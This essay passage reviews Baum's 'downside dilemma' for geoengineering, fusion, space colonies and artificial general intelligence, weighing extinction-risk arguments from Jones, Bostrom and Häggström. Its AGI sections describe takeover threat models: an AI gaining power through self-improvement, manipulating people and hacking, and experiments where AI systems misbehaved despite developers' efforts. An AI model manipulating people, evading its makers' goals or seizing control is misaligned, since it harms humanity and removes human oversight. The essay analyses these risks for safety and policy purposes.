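Baum's two papers take different positions on geoengineering research. In 2013, he and his colleagues suggested that if geoengineering would be the riskier path, people should perhaps not develop it at all, just as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens. In 2014, Baum wanted research to proceed so that a later decision would be better informed.

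Governments and investors have since put much more money into it. Funding for all methods of reflecting sunlight almost tripled in 2025, according to Chalmin's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, a review for Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology. The group's Spanish edition, *Geoingeniería en la estratosfera*, lists about €74 million from two British public agencies and €50 million for the company Stardust Solutions.

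The German broadcaster DW reported that Stardust, an Israeli-American startup, raised $60 million in venture capital. Cynthia Scharf of the Center for Future Generations told DW that such private money is "not accountable to anyone". Most scientific work is still computer modeling, but Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes a growing number of small outdoor experiments. Researchers canceled some of them after public protest.

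A private program could stop overnight if its money ran out. That would do little harm if the program were offsetting only a few tenths of a degree of warming, but it would be dangerous if the program had grown large before other countries were ready to take over.

Opposition has grown too. Many US state legislatures considered bills to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and use between 2024 and 2026, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). Tennessee passed a ban in 2024 and Florida in 2025. In December 2025, on the sidelines of the UN Environment Assembly, African countries began talks on an agreement to ban funding, experiments and patents, according to the newsletter *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)*. In April 2026 the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment, according to Geoengineering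 News's *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)*.

A ban on use fits Baum's case for abstaining, but a ban on research does so only if the temptation to use the technology is worse than ignorance about it. Someone may use the technology anyway, and ignorance would then be dangerous.

### Fusion power

By contrast, Baum thinks fusion power, space colonization and sustainable design pose no great downside dilemma. A technology avoids the dilemma if it does not threaten civilization, or does not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe. It may still be disruptive or have other drawbacks.

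Fusion power would generate electricity by joining light nuclei. Baum expects it to be clean and abundant, with fuel for thousands to billions of years and possibly no significant radioactive waste. It could power desalination and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. It would also let people leave fossil fuels in the ground until the next ice age, when their descendants might want to burn them to warm the planet.

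A fusion reactor could help someone make material for nuclear weapons, but Baum cites studies that find this risk is lower than with today's fission reactors. Replacing fission with fusion would then make the world safer. Building fusion plants in countries that have no reactors could add some risk, though probably far less than fusion would remove by limiting climate change.

Baum considers the potential benefits of fusion research large enough to justify continued funding, even though success is uncertain. He compares the work to building a cathedral, which could take a century or more. When he wrote, the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a pellet of fuel, had just obtained more energy from the fuel than the fuel had absorbed. The experiment as a whole still consumed about 100 times more energy than it produced.

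In December 2022 the same laboratory produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and in April 2025 it produced 8.6 megajoules, about four times what the lasers delivered. But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, about 35 times the output of the 2025 shot. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, has postponed its main fusion experiments to 2039. The physics has advanced faster than Baum could have known, but producing affordable electricity is a separate problem.

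### Space colonies

Self-sufficient space colonies could survive even the destruction of the Earth, but Baum opposes paying for them now. With current technology they would be extremely expensive and perhaps impossible, and refuges on Earth would protect people more cheaply. He would rather deal with present threats so that later generations survive to settle space.

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would raise the risk of catastrophe. A civilization able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also aim them at it. Colonies would probably seek independence, and their people might grow so different from those on Earth, culturally and even biologically, that war became more likely. The rockets that opened space to exploration also gave countries a way to deliver nuclear warheads within minutes. Deudney would keep the uses of space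 that help the Earth, such as environmental monitoring, and give up colonization for the foreseeable future.

If he is right, colonies could fail Baum's test even though they protect against disasters on Earth. Suppose an Earthbound civilization has a 10% chance of perishing, and colonies reduce that to 4% but add a separate 7% risk of a war that destroys everyone. The total risk is then 10.7%, slightly higher than without colonies. Colonies would make civilization safer if the added risk were below 6.25%.

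Nobody can observe how colonies would behave, so Deudney has not shown that the added risk would be that high. Distant colonies might also survive one another's wars. But Baum says that colonization carries "relatively little risk" without discussing war between worlds, which his classification needs to address. For now, the two would spend public money in much the same way, since neither wants to build colonies soon.

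### Cutting emissions

Sustainable design, Baum's remaining example, ranges from bicycles to solar panels. It passes his test most easily. Much of it is already in use, and its benefits, such as lower energy bills or better health, often outweigh its cost. Baum thinks much of it is worth having even at a net cost, because it reduces the risk of environmental catastrophe.

Lowering emissions also eases the geoengineering dilemma. It makes ordinary warming less harmful, so people have less reason to risk using the particles. If they use them anyway, the particles mask less warming, so less returns if people stop using them.

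The Royal Society cites an estimate that current policies lead to peak warming of about 3.1°C this century. Holding warming at 1.5°C would then require particles to offset 1.6°C, and if the program halted, at least 0.8°C of that warming would return within a decade. If emissions cuts limited the peak to 1.9°C, the particles would have to offset only 0.4°C, roughly the level at which a halt starts to become dangerous. The program could probably also end sooner, leaving less time for a war or a solar storm to interrupt it. Unlike the particles, the cuts would also slow ocean acidification.

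Baum and colleagues mention that badly designed emissions cuts might weaken the economy and leave society more vulnerable to other shocks. The prospect of geoengineering might weaken the will to cut emissions, although fear of a halt could strengthen it. Halstead finds it extremely unclear which effect would be stronger. If people did cut emissions less, geoengineering would have to mask more warming, and halting it would be more dangerous.

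## Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is capable across a wide range of domains, as people are. Narrow AI can do only the kind of task its makers designed it for, such as playing chess. Geoengineering deals only with global warming, whereas AGI might remove almost every danger civilization faces, but it might also kill everyone.

### The genie

Baum takes his argument about an AGI takeover from earlier writers. The most intelligent beings tend to have the most power, and an AGI could become far more intelligent than people, especially if it designed a better AGI, which then designed an even better one. The resulting system could control the world, and everyone's future would then depend on its goals.

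Baum compares this AGI to the genie in the film *Aladdin*, who is all-powerful but must serve a master. Wishes in such stories often have unintended consequences. In an example Baum borrows, programmers build an AGI to excel at chess, and it kills everyone while turning the planet into a computer that can calculate better moves.

The comparison with a genie covers only failures in which the AI does what it was told. An AI may also fail because it doesn't have the goals its makers tried to give it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points to experiments in which AI systems behaved badly even though their developers had tried to prevent it.

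Baum says AGI poses a great downside dilemma if the takeover argument has even "some chance of being correct", though he does not say it is correct. Any such chance is enough to meet his definition, but people need a rough idea of how large the risk is to decide what to do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Häggström puts the risk in double-digit percentages and notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated it at 10 to 25% in 2023.

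Baum gives three reasons why deciding not to build an AGI is hard, even given this risk. A friendly AGI could bring immense benefits, it could remove other threats to humanity, and preventing AGI might mean giving up much of ordinary computing.

### Gambling with the population

In Baum's first example, an AGI is equally likely to kill everyone or to double the number of people without making their lives any worse. The expected population is 0.5 × 2 = 1 times the current population, so it doesn't change. If the chance of success is 51%, the expected population rises by 2%, so launching is the better choice under the expected-value rule. Under the survival-first rule, neither gamble is acceptable if humanity is otherwise safe.

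Baum also considers larger gains. If success multiplied the population by ten, any extinction risk below 90% would be acceptable under the expected-value rule. If it multiplied the population by a thousand, the limit would be 99.9%.

The problem with this reasoning is clearer when people repeat the gamble. If humanity takes the 51% gamble ten times, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.51^10, or about 0.12%. The expected population still rises by 22%, because the population is 1,024 times as large in the one case in 840 where humanity survives. Following the expected-value rule at every step therefore almost certainly leads to extinction.

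The economist Tyler Cowen put nearly the same game to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In the transcript, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Bankman-Fried was willing to accept a 49% chance of losing the Earth for a 51% chance of a second one. Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence". Cowen's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) relays a report that the judge in Bankman-Fried's fraud case had brought up his willingness to take that bet.

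Bankman-Fried added the useful caveat that a second Earth doubles the total value only if people from the first would not have settled it anyway. This also applies to Baum's gamble. If humanity would eventually double its numbers without AGI, a successful launch only brings that growth forward, and a 51% chance of success is far too low to justify launching.

In Baum's other example, AGI carries a 50% risk of extinction and everything else carries a 60% risk. If a successful AGI removes all the other threats, launching it lowers the risk to 50%. The survival-first rule then favors launching, and so does the expected-value rule, unless life with AGI would be at least a fifth worse than life without it.

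If the AGI leaves the other threats in place, however, humanity has to survive both the AGI and those threats, and the chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. To improve the odds of survival, a successful AGI would have to cut the other risks from 60% to below 20%.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Baum describes his gambles in terms of numbers of people, but AI might also make each person much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk that gain would justify. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year people use it. He says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

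The model compares the value of a year of life with a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so the ratio, *v*, is roughly 6. If *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk, people should keep using the AI until

*v* = *g*/*δ*.

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. They should stop when *v* reaches 10.

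How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

With a coefficient of 2, well-being approaches an upper limit however rich people become. They should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is less than the starting *v* of 6, so people should stop at once in both cases.

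Jones then adds longer lives to the model. In this version, humanity risks extinction only once, when it adopts the AI. If it survives, the economy grows by 10% a year and the death rate may fall by half, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
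|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than wealth does because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption. With a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Extra years of life keep their value much better, and extinction also takes away years of life. Amodei's range of 10 to 25% would therefore be too high if AI brought only wealth, but acceptable if it also doubled life expectancy.

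In another example, Jones assumes that the same number of people are born every year. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of up to 50%, as in Baum's break-even gamble. Such a planner would also consider a 10% chance of extinction no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and that their view could lower the acceptable risks.

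### Surgery or roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also argues for AGI on the grounds that it could lengthen lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient considering a risky operation for heart disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die each day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI could prevent most of these deaths.

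He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With AI's help, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Solving for *x* gives a threshold of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The result depends heavily on how many years AI would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

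Bostrom's patient is similar to Baum's sick gambler, who also faces death and might win the money for a cure. Bostrom and Baum differ more over whose survival counts. Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work, while Baum considers future generations a large part of what is at stake. An individual is certain to die eventually without AGI, so even a very dangerous cure can look attractive. Civilization can outlive its members because new generations replace them, so someone who puts its survival first would accept a 97% risk from AGI only if civilization were even more likely to perish without it.

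The 97% threshold applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting, which gives researchers time to make the AI safer but means more people die before it can help them. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in risk is greater than the share of people who die that year but whom a launch would have saved. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about two and a half years, by which time the risk is 3.4%. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, because waiting reduces the risk so slowly.

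He concludes that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Researchers would probably learn most in the first months after they have the real system to test. In many of his examples, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

But the formula overstates the loss of life from a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of the population dies each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.75% a year, because most people alive today are far from death. With that rate, the recommended wait in the first example rises from two and a half years to more than four.

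### Who agrees to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for leaving out future people, whom many living people care about. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström considers this an excuse and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which question to study first.

Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom partly allows for such caution by giving extra years less value as lives get longer, which lengthens the recommended waits somewhat. But he bases his measure of caution on health economics research, which may not reflect how people feel about risking everyone's life at once.

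A patient can also refuse surgery, whereas a few companies could launch an AGI without asking anyone else. Häggström points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. In his 2025 essay, Häggström accepts that medical rules of consent cannot apply directly, since giving every person a veto would prohibit any project that affects many people. He argues for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his reply to Bostrom, he calls the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum.

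Even a majority vote would leave some people facing a risk they had rejected, and future generations could not vote. Bostrom's own analysis suggests that people alive today would disagree. Those who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch, while those who are young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting.

### Many launches and many rivals

Baum treats whether humanity should launch an AGI as a single decision. Bostrom accepts that AGI may instead arrive through many small advances, but he expects his reasoning to hold in that case too. A fixed limit on risk is harder to apply to a series of releases than to a single launch.

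The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. His own figure is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the same company and its rivals will release more models. If every release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^*n*, which falls below one half at the 35th. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

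The risks may not be independent. If they all depend on whether current training methods produce dangerous goals, safe releases are some evidence that later ones will be safe too, and the total risk is lower. But that evidence is weaker if the later models are much more capable.

Competition can also give a company a reason to launch an AGI that it would otherwise hold back. Suppose two companies are racing to build one. A successful launch is worth 100 to the company that launches first and nothing to the other. Any launch has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth −1,000 to each company. Launching first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120, while letting the rival launch is worth −200. A company that expects its rival to launch therefore does better by launching first, although both would be better off if neither launched.

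If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the two figures become −1,920 and −2,000. The advantage of going first is still 80, so the greater danger does not slow the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same effect in a more detailed model, where the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out of each competitor's decision about timing.

This result depends on each company expecting the other to launch. If each could trust the other to hold back, it would compare −120 with zero and wait. Tan cites earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who studied the choice before a race begins and found that cooperation can last if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan's model starts with the race under way.

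Tan suggests that developers be liable for unsafe launches and that they share the winner's prize. In the example above, if the companies split the 100 equally, each would get −160 whichever launched, so neither would gain by going first.

Distrust can make even a cautious company hurry. According to Häggström, OpenAI began partly because its founders distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led to the creation of Anthropic and xAI. Suppose a company thinks its own AGI would have a 20% chance of ending civilization and its rival's would have a 30% chance. The survival-first rule favors launching first if the company cannot stop its rival, but it might favor launching neither AGI if both companies could agree to wait.

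### Does a better life make people more careful?

Baum suggests that improving people's lives could reduce the risk from AGI, since desperate people have more reason to gamble. He mentions cutting greenhouse gas emissions and helping the world's poor, but adds that the value of this approach depends on how AGI is developed.

Jones's model supports the idea that poverty makes people more willing to gamble. With log utility and a 2% yearly risk, the average American should stop using the AI immediately. Someone who consumes a tenth as much has a *v* of only about 3.7, below the stopping point of 5. By the same formula, that person should want to use the AI for another 13 years, at a total risk of 23%.

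But the people who decide whether to launch an AGI are unlikely to be poor. Häggström thinks AI companies keep racing because they believe someone else will build the technology anyway, trust themselves more than their rivals, are confident they can solve the safety problems, and have commercial reasons to continue. Reducing poverty would not change any of this, though it might help more if voters or governments made the decision.

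Reducing other threats to civilization, such as nuclear war, would also help because humanity would have less need for an AGI to prevent them. Bostrom finds that if effective treatments for aging arrived without AGI, people who cared about the distant future could reasonably wait much longer for a safer launch.

### Limits on AI capability

Ten years after his paper on the dilemma, Baum examined the AI systems behind chatbots in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024). He lists six abilities that might let an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing economic value. He adds dangerous goals as a seventh item. In simplified form, he multiplies the chance that an AI could take over by the chance that its goals would then lead to catastrophe.

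Baum judged that the models of the time fell well short of the abilities needed. He thought later models might also fall short, but experts disagreed and existing models had already shown unexpected abilities, so he concluded that there was some risk. He recommended watching for warning signs and taking stronger measures if they appeared.

AI has advanced a great deal since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". That November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI was already speeding up scientific discovery. This is close to one of the abilities on Baum's list, so under his advice the case for stronger measures has grown.

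Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) reports that developers would have to show their safeguards work before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The two executives said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. They also warned that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if its goals were good.

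These limits would apply to capability because nobody can measure the risk of extinction directly. They would also replace a single launch decision with a series of smaller ones. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

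A limit on perplexity would help only if the models that predict text best are also the most dangerous. If developers found ways to make a model better at planning or hacking without improving its predictions, a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

Any agreement would also need enforcement. Baum feared this might require giving up ordinary computers, because he thought an AGI could run on any sufficiently powerful machine, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials. Bostrom describes a more limited option, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that their biggest AI centers are idle. That could work while advanced AI depends on such centers. But Bostrom warns that hardware and software could keep improving during a long pause until people could build superintelligence on consumer machines,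 which inspectors could not realistically monitor.
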